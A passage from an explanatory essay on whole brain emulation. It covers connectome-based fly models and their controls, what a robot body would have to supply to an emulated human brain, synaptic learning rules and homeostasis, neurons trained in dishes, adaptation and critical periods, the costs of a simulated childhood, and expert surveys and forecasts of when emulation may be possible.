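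In the notation used earlier, someone watching a fly walk sees only the result of d(O(t)). If d is flexible and trained enough, a fly network, a worm network and perhaps a random network can all produce the same walk. Successful walking is therefore weak evidence about the brain model's own rules, which an emulation has to reproduce. The problem gets worse if modellers also train the synapses, because training can overwrite the biological values.

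Brunton and colleagues also wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. In the peer reviews that eLife published with *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, reviewers pointed out that the team had not tested this. One reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network and to try a shuffled version of the connectome. Another suggested that the worm may be a lucky choice, because its nervous system already produces rhythms for crawling and walking is also rhythmic. Steering by sight might be harder to achieve this way. A third asked how the team could have recognized the model as meaningless if they had not built it that way, for instance if it had contained a fly's brain with correct sensory wiring. Behaviour alone would not have revealed the problem, but comparing the model's neurons with recordings from living flies might have.

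### Comparing the real wiring with shuffled wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran the kind of controls the reviewers wanted, though with a fly's connectome in a fly's body. They kept the wiring of the fly's brain fixed and trained an encoder for the senses, a decoder for the muscles, a set of properties for each neuron and a shared rule for updating the neurons. The network first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control the body, then improved through reinforcement learning. It could start walking from rest, walk straight, turn and fly.

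They gave the same training to three other controllers. The first used the fly's wiring, shuffled but with each neuron keeping its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The second had the same number of neurons and connections, joined at random. The third was a standard artificial network with more adjustable numbers. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the body's direction while walking.

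| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled fly wiring | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard artificial network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The fly wiring did best in every condition and also learned fastest. This suggests that a connectome contains information that helps control the body it evolved with, which supports building these models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only the fly network had connections of different strengths. But when Jin and colleagues made all its connections equally strong, it still did better than the shuffled and random networks.

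The shuffled network also learned to walk, and its error on straight paths was less than three degrees larger than the real wiring's. A viewer might not notice the difference in a video, so showing that the real wiring helps requires measuring it against controls.

Even the best of these controllers isn't a copy of a fly's brain. Each of its neurons has a state of 32 numbers instead of a voltage, and training determined many of the model's properties. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, while Berg and colleagues, who mapped the male fly, treat the neurons that release it as inhibitory. If Berg and colleagues are right, the model walks well despite having the wrong sign for a whole class of connections.

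Some researchers have extended this work to the zebrafish, a vertebrate much closer to humans than a fly is. Brunton and colleagues cite a 2025 model of the zebrafish circuits that link vision to movement, and Jin and colleagues cite work in which simulated agents reproduced activity patterns from across the fish's brain. These are still models of a small fish's circuits for swimming and seeing.

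### What a robot would have to supply to a human brain

Removing a human brain for scanning cuts all the nerves that connect it to the body. Engineers would have to reconnect each cut fibre to something that sends or receives the right kind of signal. For a copy of an adult brain, they would also need to know where each fibre used to lead. Otherwise, a touch on the thumb might feel like a touch on the wrist. Eon had this problem with a fly, and a human brain has millions of such fibres.

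Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, which carry signals that the retina has already processed. The workshop paper *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) explains that the retina detects edges and movement, adjusts for contrast and compresses its output before anything reaches the brain. A robot would therefore need a model of the retina to process its cameras' output in the same way. Some newer cameras work more like the retina because they register changes in brightness instead of whole frames, but they leave out the steady signals that the brain also needs.

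Touch would probably be harder. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, according to Zador and colleagues, so a pad of two square centimetres has nearly 500. They detect texture, pressure, vibration and the first signs of an object slipping. A hand with one pressure sensor per finger could grasp a cup, but it would give the brain almost none of the information it normally uses to hold one. Balance is easier because robots already carry sensors for rotation and acceleration, which the inner ear also measures.

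The spinal cord controls many reflexes by itself. It pulls a hand away from a hot pan before the brain has registered the pain, and it adjusts muscles that stretch unexpectedly. A scan of the brain alone would leave out the spinal cord. Engineers could preserve, map and emulate it too, or they could write controllers that do a similar job. Controllers would be much easier to build, but a good one could hide errors in the brain's commands, which is the weakness Carboncopies found in Eon's fly.

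The robot would also have to react quickly. The reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns takes about 10 milliseconds, and the fastest stretch reflexes in the arm take about 30. Corrections that pass through the brain usually arrive within 100 milliseconds. At the speed of the 86-billion-neuron simulation described earlier, 30 milliseconds of brain activity would take two to three and a half seconds to compute. A robot that started to topple might fall before it could correct its balance.

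Distance adds to the delay. An emulation that needs tens of thousands of chips would fill a building, so the robot would have to communicate with it by radio and cable. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away would add at least 10 milliseconds to each round trip. Because of this delay, fast reflexes would have to run inside the robot.

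A simulated body avoids these problems because programmers can slow the physics to match the brain. But they can't slow the human teachers, so a ten-minute lesson would take almost 11 hours at that simulation's best speed, 65 times slower than real time.

A brain also receives constant signals from inside the body about breathing, heartbeat, temperature, and how full the stomach and bladder are. A robot has no lungs or stomach, but the emulated brain's breathing circuits would still send commands to breathe. If no signals came back showing that the lungs had filled and carbon dioxide was low, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating. Engineers would need to simulate these organs even if the robot had no use for them.

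The emulation would also need hormones. Adrenaline and cortisol rise under stress and affect the brain for minutes or hours, while sex hormones reshape it over years. A raised emulation would need a simulated puberty, or its developers would have to decide to leave it out. Hormones also matter for teaching. Zador and colleagues point out that emotions provide feedback for learning. For example, a speaker embarrassed by a public correction avoids repeating the mistake. In a person, embarrassment comes with a hot face and a racing heart, and nobody knows how well an emulation would learn from embarrassment without them.

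In their draft of 1 October 2026, Zador and colleagues describe most modern robots as rigid and wasteful of energy, with more motors than they need, and as poor at adapting to unfamiliar objects and surfaces. Human limbs, by contrast, store and release energy in springy tendons, which reduces the nervous system's work. Zador and colleagues also write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. That failure is partly due to software. People operating robot arms by remote control can do household tasks that the robots can't yet do reliably on their own, so a human brain might do more with the same machine.

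### Whether a generic body would be enough

A generic humanoid body would be much cheaper than one built to match a particular person. The main argument for using one is that human brains can adapt, as they do when people learn to use artificial limbs. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an adequate body would do for early emulations. Carboncopies, despite its criticism of Eon, allows that steering a body through built-in controllers may be acceptable in an upload, because thought, memory and feeling are the most important parts of a person. Many people with severe paralysis keep their memories and character while controlling very little of their bodies.

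Zador and colleagues point out that brains evolved together with bodies and that their circuits make use of the body's details. A fly's visual system suits the way the scene moves during flight, and an owl locates sounds using tiny differences in when they reach each ear, which depend on the shape of its head. A network designed for one kind of body often fails in a very different one. Brunton and colleagues add that an unrealistic connection between brain and body can make the whole model meaningless, even when the brain and body models are each accurate.

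These objections are stronger the more the new body differs from the original. The body of a humanoid robot with two arms, two eyes and a head of normal size is far closer to a human body than a fly's body is to a worm's. The missing internal signals seem a more serious difference than the shape of the limbs. People with paralysis still have hearts, lungs and hormones, so their experience isn't evidence that a brain could manage without them.

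A copy of an adult brain would have to change habits suited to its old body, while an emulation raised from infancy could grow up with the robot's arms as its own. But much of an infant's inborn behaviour, such as sucking, crying and gripping, depends on a human body and a responsive parent.

In either case, the brain or the decoder has to learn before the brain and the body can work together. If the brain learns, its synapses must change as a living brain's do. If engineers train the decoder instead, they repeat the method of the digital sphinx. They would have to train the decoder if the emulation's weights were frozen, and a robot that then walked well might do so entirely because of the decoder.

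## What experiments on learning say about teaching an emulation

Most existing brain models, including Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model, have fixed weights, so they cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues warn at the start of their survey that it covers plasticity and neuromodulation only briefly, though these are the two subjects that matter most for teaching.

A frozen-weight copy of a person would be worse off than most patients with amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of his hippocampus, a structure that people need to form new memories of events. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. He still got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror over three days of practice, although he didn't remember practising. A frozen copy might keep a sentence in mind for a few seconds, as activity circulating among its neurons, but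 it couldn't get better at tracing the star with practice.

### Learning from milliseconds to years

To make an emulation teachable, modellers would have to reproduce changes that take anything from a fraction of a second to years.

| Timescale | What changes | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred milliseconds | a burst of spikes briefly strengthens or weakens a synapse | adjusts how strongly neurons respond |
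| Seconds to minutes | joint activity of two neurons starts a longer change | new associations |
| About an hour | new proteins stabilize the change | memories that last beyond the lesson |
| Hours to days | a neuron rescales all its incoming synapses | stable activity |
| Days to weeks | some synapses form and others disappear | practised skills |
| Days to years | memories become established in the neocortex | general knowledge |

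The slowest process depends on two memory systems. According to Zador and colleagues, the hippocampus can record an episode after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex changes slowly and learns what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the brain replays recent activity from the hippocampus, which gradually builds lasting memories in the neocortex. An emulation of a human brain would therefore probably have to sleep. Otherwise, it might remember each lesson for a while but never generalize from it.

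Because scanning destroys the brain, it can't show the same synapse before and after a lesson. Microscopes can follow synapses in living animals, but only a tiny share of them. *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* tracked thousands of boutons, the swellings where output fibres form synapses, while mice learned a new movement. New boutons were more likely than others to be active during rewarded movements, and many of the boutons active during unrewarded movements disappeared. A mouse brain would have about 260 billion synapses at the density of the MICrONS sample, so the study followed far fewer than one in a million.

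It can be unclear even where in the brain the changes happen. Some neuroscientists think that when an animal learns a movement in under an hour, most of the change happens in areas that send signals to the motor cortex. But *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* points out that synapses in cortical tissue can change within seconds in a dish.

Another approach is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure what has changed. Each preserved neuron gives one measurement. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the modellers would need. Neurons in a dish also lack sleep, hormones and a body, all of which affect learning.

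### An update rule with a worked example

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. His idea doesn't explain how anyone learns from praise or correction, which arrive after the act. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review rules that add a third factor. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if a neuromodulator arrives before the trace has faded:

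weight change = learning rate × eligibility trace × neuromodulator signal

Δw = η × e × M, where e = e₀ × exp(−t/τ)

The trace starts at e₀ and shrinks with the time t since the neurons were active together. The time constant τ is how long the trace takes to fall to 37% of e₀. M is often the reward the learner received minus the reward it expected. It is positive after a pleasant surprise, negative after a disappointment, and zero when the reward is as expected.

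Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle and grasps it on the third try. Suppose the tries are one second apart and the milk arrives one second after the last. Each try leaves a trace of 1 at its own synapses, the learning rate is 0.1, and M is 0.5. If the time constant is one second, the trace of the successful try has fallen to 0.37 when the milk arrives, so its synapses change by 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.018. The table gives the changes for all three tries with different time constants.

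| Time constant | First try (miss) | Second try (miss) | Third try (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 second | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 10 seconds | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The baby learns nothing with the shortest trace, and with the longest, the misses get nearly as much credit as the success. Theorists used reasoning like this to predict that traces for simple actions would last between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Experimenters confirmed this years later in the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions, and found longer traces elsewhere.

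| Where | Neuromodulator | Effect on the synapse | Worked after a delay of | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | dopamine | strengthening | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Cortex | noradrenaline | strengthening | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex | serotonin | weakening | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | dopamine | strengthening | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

These results, largely from slices of rodent brain, show that modellers can't use one rule with one time constant everywhere. The relevant chemical also varies. Dopamine helped strengthen synapses in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex. Zador and colleagues add that dopamine signals differ from region to region, so the single number M is also a simplification.

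An error in the time constant would change what the emulation learned from a lesson. If the constant were ten times too long, a teacher's "no" might weaken the synapses behind everything the emulation had done in the previous ten seconds, not just the mistake. The emulation would also need something to produce M. A complete copy would include the dopamine neurons, but they respond to events such as the taste of milk or the pain of a burn. One of the goals Zador and colleagues list for the next five years is sensors for force, pressure and temperature that would make a robot pull back from harm.

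### How small errors add up

Suppose a slightly wrong rule makes a weight grow 0.1% too much each day. After 18 years, or 6,570 days, the weight is 1.001^6,570, or about 700, times too large. If it instead shrinks by 0.1% a day, about one seven-hundredth of it is left. Brains correct drift, and a good model would too, so this example is not a forecast. If some process removes even 1% of the excess each day, the weight levels off at about 11% too large.

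Biologists call such corrections homeostasis, as they do the control of body temperature. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) describes a classic experiment on neurons that normally fire about five times a second. A change in the chemistry of the dish altered their firing rate, but over the next 24 hours it returned to normal. The neurons did this by synaptic scaling, in which a neuron multiplies the strength of all its incoming synapses by the same factor, for instance 0.78.

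Scaling multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Suppose that half of a neuron's synapses grow 0.1% too much each day while the other half follow the correct rule. Scaling can hold the total synaptic weight steady, but over 18 years the faulty half's share would rise from 50% to 99.9%. The neuron would lose almost everything stored in the other half, but a test of firing rates would not detect the fault because the neuron would still fire at a normal rate.

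Learning can also go wrong much faster. Under Hebb's rule, a stronger synapse makes two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapse again. Zenke and Gerstner compare this to the shriek of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* says that activity runs away within seconds or minutes, while scaling takes hours or days. In simulations that Zenke and Gerstner review, a network stayed stable only if the correction took no longer than seconds to minutes. They say this figure could be off by a factor of 5 or 10, but think a factor of 100 is unlikely.

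They conclude that brains must also have fast corrections, perhaps including one that weakens a neuron's synapses when it fires too much. Modellers who don't know what these corrections are have to invent substitutes, which may keep the network stable but may not preserve the same memories as the real mechanisms.

Some models may need no added correction to keep firing rates stable. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes a detailed simulation of cortex whose synapses can change, unlike those in most large models. Individual synapses gained more when they strengthened than they lost when they weakened, but weakening was more common, and firing rates stayed stable. Nobody has run such a model for nearly as long as a childhood.

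### Living neurons trained in a dish

Living neurons already have working update rules, so experimenters can try to teach them without knowing the rules. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of neurons to the video game Pong, in a system they called DishBrain. According to the ethics paper *Playing Brains*, the team grew about a million cortical cells, from rodent embryos or human stem cells, on each grid of electrodes. Pulses in one area of the grid represented the ball, and activity in another area moved the paddle.

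A hit produced a short, regular pulse, and a miss produced several seconds of irregular stimulation. The team expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable. Within five minutes of play the cultures seemed to learn, while control cultures, including some that played without feedback, did not. This suggests that the feedback mattered. The effect was small, however, and rallies rarely lasted more than a hit or two. A group of neuroscientists later objected to the word "sentience", because a culture can adjust its activity without feeling anything.

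A later paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. The cultures did better when both were limited to the few games a culture can play in one session. The comparison does not measure how good either can become, since a program can play millions of games.

In 2026 Cortical Labs, the Australian company where Kagan works, moved on to teaching neurons to play Doom. Each of its machines contains about 200,000 human neurons, according to Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026). At first the player walked into walls and shot at them, but it later began to hit enemies more often. The cells live for only about six months and don't yet give consistent results. The company released the work as a video and code, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer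 made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026).

The company's staff also adjust the signals they send to the neurons according to how the neurons respond. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the software, as it did in the digital sphinx. The team could test this by holding the software fixed, or by replacing the neurons' activity with random spikes, and seeing whether the player still improved.

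Other groups work with organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 a team at Indiana University used one to help identify speakers from recordings of their voices, and accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days. A drug that blocks plasticity removed the improvement, which is good evidence that the tissue itself had changed. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained mouse organoids to balance a simulated pole on a cart. The organoids did better when a program chose the training pulses based on recent results than when it chose them at random, but the gains disappeared after a 45-minute rest.

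These experiments show that feedback can change living neural tissue, which is the minimum that teaching requires. But Pong and Doom involve no language or other people, and a skill that disappears in under an hour is much less than an education requires. The experiments also don't identify the update rules, which an emulation would need in explicit form.

### How adults adapt to a new body

If an adult copy had the right learning rules, experiments on people with altered senses and limbs could suggest how long the copy would need to get used to a robot body. The easiest adjustments take days. When someone puts on new glasses, the reflex that steadies the eyes is wrong by a fixed proportion, and Zador and colleagues write that the cerebellum corrects it over hours to days. A robot whose cameras magnified slightly too much would pose a similar problem.

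In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton tested a much larger change by wearing lenses that turned the world upside down. *Exploring the effects of ecological activities during exposure to optical prisms* reports that he wore them for several hours a day over eight days, during ordinary activities such as walking, and that his movements became much more natural. Researchers disagree about whether the world also comes to look normal. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity* repeats an account of people whose vision righted itself after they wore goggles that swapped left and right. But in 1999 David Linden and colleagues studied four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days, and although all four quickly learned to act correctly, none reported upright vision. An adult copy might likewise learn to use its robot body well while its senses still seemed strange.

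Cochlear implants are a closer comparison, because they replace the normal input to a nerve with a much cruder artificial one, using around 20 electrodes in place of thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear. In *A prospective cohort study of cochlear implantation as a treatment for tinnitus*, people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak recognized 3% to 6% of speech before the operation and 76% to 79% two years later. The time constant of this improvement was 2.7 months, so they made about 90% of their gains in the first six months.

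Results are worse with background noise. *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults* reports average scores after two years of 92% in quiet and 62% in noise. In *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration*, understanding in noise stopped improving after six months, while understanding in quiet kept improving for a year. Individuals also differ widely. *Long-Term Auditory, Tinnitus, and Psychological Outcomes After Cochlear Implantation in Single-Sided Deafness* reports that people who received an implant for one deaf ear scored 53% on average with it after six months, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

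Brain-computer interfaces connect neurons directly to a machine. In a 2013 study at the University of Pittsburgh, a woman with paralysis controlled a robot arm through electrodes in her motor cortex. She could move it freely in three dimensions on the second day of training, and after 13 weeks she could also turn its wrist and close its hand. Researchers fitted the decoder to her neural activity, so only part of the improvement was her own learning.

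Researchers in Pittsburgh and at Carnegie Mellon University tested the limits of such learning in monkeys that moved a cursor with activity in their motor cortex. The researchers then changed how that activity moved the cursor. When the new link relied on patterns the neurons already tended to produce, the monkeys learned it within hours. When it required unfamiliar patterns, they mostly failed to learn it within a day, though later work showed that gradual practice over several days could help. Engineers who connected an adult copy to its robot at random would give it a much larger version of the harder problem.

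Adults can also learn to use a limb they never had. The Third Thumb is a robotic finger that straps on beside the little finger, and the wearer moves it by pressing with the big toes. The same toe pressure always gives the same thumb position, according to *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control*, so any improvement comes from the wearer. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues had 20 people train with the thumb for five days. The participants learned to build towers with it while blindfolded or doing arithmetic. Brain scans showed small changes in how the brain represented the hand, and these had faded in the people the team scanned again a week later.

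These results suggest that an adult copy with working plasticity might move its robot usefully within days and need months to a year to make good use of its senses. But most of the people studied had only one sense or limb changed. An adult copy would find every sense and every muscle different at once, and no experiment has tested a change nearly that large.

### Critical periods in childhood

Nearly all the implant users in those studies had learned language by ear before they went deaf. In children born deaf, the response to an implant depends on the age at which they get it. Anu Sharma and colleagues found in 2002 that children who got an implant by about three and a half had normally timed brain responses to sound within six months of getting it. In most of those who got one after age seven, the responses stayed abnormally slow.

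A critical period is a time when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel established the best-known example in the 1960s by closing one eye of young kittens. In the fourth and fifth weeks of life, closing an eye for three or four days was enough to change how the visual cortex responded to it. Kittens that had one eye closed for their first three months recovered little sight in it afterwards. In an adult cat, closing an eye for more than a year had no detectable effect. According to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*, microscopy has since shown that even a short closure of one eye removes many inhibitory synapses.

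Surgeons in India have restored sight to children born with cataracts, as part of a project the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha started. In 2011 his team tested five of them, aged 8 to 17, within two days of their operations. The children could match objects by sight alone or by touch alone, but they did little better than chance when they had to pick out by sight an object they had just felt. Some improved greatly within about a week. Other abilities are harder to recover. Canadian researchers tested people whose cataracts had been removed in their first months of life and found that, at least nine years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of their features.

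Late learning is therefore possible, but some early losses are permanent. If a raised emulation had poor cameras during its first simulated months, better ones installed later might not repair the damage. Critical periods may also affect social learning, since children raised with very little human contact often have lasting difficulties with other people.

An emulation would have these periods only if its model included the processes that open and close them. In mice, the maturing of certain inhibitory neurons opens the critical period for vision, and a drug that strengthens inhibition can open it early. An emulation that stayed as changeable as an infant's brain might forget old things as easily as it learned new ones.

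Growth and pruning would also make the computation harder. Parts of a toddler's cortex have about 50% more synapses per unit volume than an adult's, and pruning in the frontal cortex continues into the twenties. If the whole brain had 50% more synapses, storing them at 16 bytes each would take about 4.1 petabytes instead of 2.7. The software would have to create and delete connections between neurons on different chips while the model ran. It would also need rules for where a growing fibre goes, and nobody can write those rules for a human brain.

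Starting from an infant's brain would spare the modellers some of this work. Zador and colleagues point out that genes and early development give a brain its main areas, its overall wiring and some useful circuits, such as those in the visual cortex that detect edges. Modellers could copy those circuits without knowing how they formed, but they would still have to model everything that develops after the scan.

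### The time and cost of a simulated childhood

Eighteen years is about 158,000 hours. On 20,000 chips, the middle of the range calculated earlier, that comes to about 3.2 billion chip-hours, which would cost $6.3 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

| Chips | Speed | Time to reach 18 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | biological | 18 years | 1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
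| 20,000 | biological | 18 years | 3.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 40,000 | biological | 18 years | 6.3 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 20,000 | five times faster | 3.6 years | 0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |

For comparison, the US Department of Agriculture put the cost of raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17 at about $234,000. Paying human carers $30 an hour for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years would add only about $3.2 million to the emulation's bill. Playmates would cost far more if they were emulations too, since a class of 20 would cost $126 billion at biological speed. But the developers would pay for a successful education only once, because they could copy the educated emulation.

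The last row of the table is cheaper because the number of chips depends mostly on memory, so a faster model would use the same machines for less time. Five times biological speed is near the limit calculated earlier, and existing simulations are far slower. The 86-billion-neuron simulation, at its best speed, would take about 1,170 years to simulate 18 years of brain activity.

A physical robot would rule out running the emulation faster than normal speed. A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like more than two seconds to a brain running five times faster. The robot's motors would seem just as slow, so the emulation would learn timing that was wrong at normal speed. Zador and colleagues add that a real robot cannot reset after a mistake. A child falls thousands of times while learning to walk, and a robot that did the same would need frequent repairs.

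A simulated world can run as fast as the brain, and programmers can pause it or undo a fall, but human teachers still talk at normal speed. To an emulation running five times faster, a three-second sentence would seem to take 15 seconds. Software characters could keep up, but the emulation would then learn how to treat people from programs. A mixed schedule might work better. If the emulation spent a third of its childhood asleep and a third practicing alone, both at five times normal speed, and the remaining third with people at normal speed, the childhood would take 8.4 years and cost about $2.9 billion.

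The first attempts would probably go wrong, perhaps only after years. At biological speed, an emulation that developed abnormally by the age of five would already have cost about $1.8 billion. Its developers could save the model's state regularly and restart from an earlier one with corrected rules, but this would help only if they could tell when the error began and the saved state did not already contain its effects.

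## Surveys and forecasts of whether and when it will be possible

Nobody can yet test whether a human emulation would work, so several researchers have asked experts for their judgement. They have mostly asked whether a preserved brain still contains a person's memories, which matters for an adult copy. Fewer have asked when an emulation might exist. None of the forecasts below covers the whole proposal, which includes a robot body and an upbringing.

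### What neuroscientists, physicians and preservation specialists think

The largest survey of neuroscientists is by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?* Between August and October 2024, they emailed 273 specialists in how brains store memories, whom they found mainly by searching published papers, and 3,830 people listed in the booklets of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They offered the specialists $75 and the others $20. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted emulation enthusiasts in particular. However, only 33 specialists (12%) and 279 of the others (7%) started the survey, and 230 of those 312 people finished it.

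About 70% of the participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. Fewer, 46%, thought it possible in principle to extract a particular memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static map of an entire brain down to its individual molecules, and 32% disagreed.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for probabilities, telling participants to assume that the preservation had gone well.

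| Would it be possible in theory to… | Median probability |
|---|---|
| decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain? | 41% |
| make an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| make the same emulation, using recordings from that individual's brain cells as well? | 62% |

The 41% is a poor summary of opinion because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The first two medians are also surprisingly close, given that reproducing all of a brain's memory behaviour requires far more information than decoding a few memories. Some participants may have thought that structure preserves either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and others may have guessed. For copying an adult, the 40% is more relevant than the 62% because researchers can record only a tiny fraction of a living donor's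 neurons.

The memory specialists' median answer to the first question was 30%, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

Physicians were more doubtful in a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. In October 2025, 334 US physicians answered questions through Sermo, a website for verified doctors. The researchers set quotas for each specialty, recruited 150 primary care physicians and 184 other specialists, and paid them $28 or $43 each. The invitation named the subject, so doctors with strong views on it could choose to take part.

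The main question described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses, including the location of important molecules. The physicians estimated the probability that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. Their median estimate was 25.5%.

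Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% figure with survival rates for emergency treatments such as resuscitation after cardiac arrest. The comparison is misleading because those rates count patients who survived, while the 25.5% is an opinion about whether information remains in a brain assumed to be in excellent condition. Someone would still have to invent a way to revive the patient. The question also didn't specify emulation as the method.

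McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people, chosen from their own professional networks and the speakers at a biostasis conference, and 22 responded. Most respondents had worked in the field for more than five years. Respondents judged that emulation would probably be the first revival method developed, but disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person. Of the 21 who answered a question about what would convince them that a brain had kept its memories, 17 accepted traceable wiring and 4 said that no such measurement could convince them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

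Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie helped write all three studies, and both work in biostasis. Their questions look reasonable, but it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the answers to repeat the surveys.

Members of the public have given much earlier dates for a related technology, the revival of cryopreserved bodies. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, the median guess was that this would be possible in 40 years. The researchers removed the most extreme answers as invalid, which may have excluded some people who thought it would take many centuries.

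### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

The neuroscientists also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers for a human were 2075, 2125 and 2200. The middle date is approximate because participants had to choose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. About 10% of them thought there was less than a 10% chance that a human would ever be emulated.

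Schons is much more optimistic in his essay for Asimov Press. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic, and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would extend his range for a human to the late 2090s.

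| Forecast | Worm | Fly or small fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, median | 2045 | not asked | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, optimistic | no date | 2029–2034 | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Schons, with his longest delay | no date | no date | 2040s | late 2090s |

Schons based his dates on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. The dates depend on investors or governments providing about $100 million for the small brains and far more for the large ones. They also depend on software taking over nearly all the proofreading of brain maps, and on researchers being able to infer neurons' activity from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative.

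His date for the mouse looks especially early. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a 2026 article from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The map would then arrive between 2036 and 2041, and modellers would need it before they could finish the emulation.

In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute described a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". It also estimated three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, the same range as Schons. The two estimates are not independent, because Anton Arkhipov, the Allen Institute scientist interviewed for the article, co-wrote the survey of the field that Schons led.

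Part of the gap between Schons and the neuroscientists may come from their forecasting different things. The neuroscientists' questionnaire defined an emulation as a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it came from. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, and he treats copying one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. He is therefore forecasting something closer to the starting point for a raised emulation than to a copy of an adult.

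It is less clear whether the model he has in mind could learn. He says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring, but the 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets his forecast as being about a model with frozen weights. If that is right, even the late 2040s would be too early for an emulation that could be taught.

### Sceptics and the McGovern researchers

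Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist at Georgia Tech, believes that mind uploading will eventually work but thinks even forecasts that put it at the end of this century are too optimistic. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes him as writing that he "would be shocked" if it worked within 100 years, though he thinks it might work within 200.

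In 2013, Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for his work on brain-computer interfaces, argued that no engineer could reproduce a brain in a computer, because its most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. But unpredictability alone doesn't rule out an emulation, any more than it rules out computer models of the weather. Nicolelis would need to show that the brain does something no computer can calculate even approximately.

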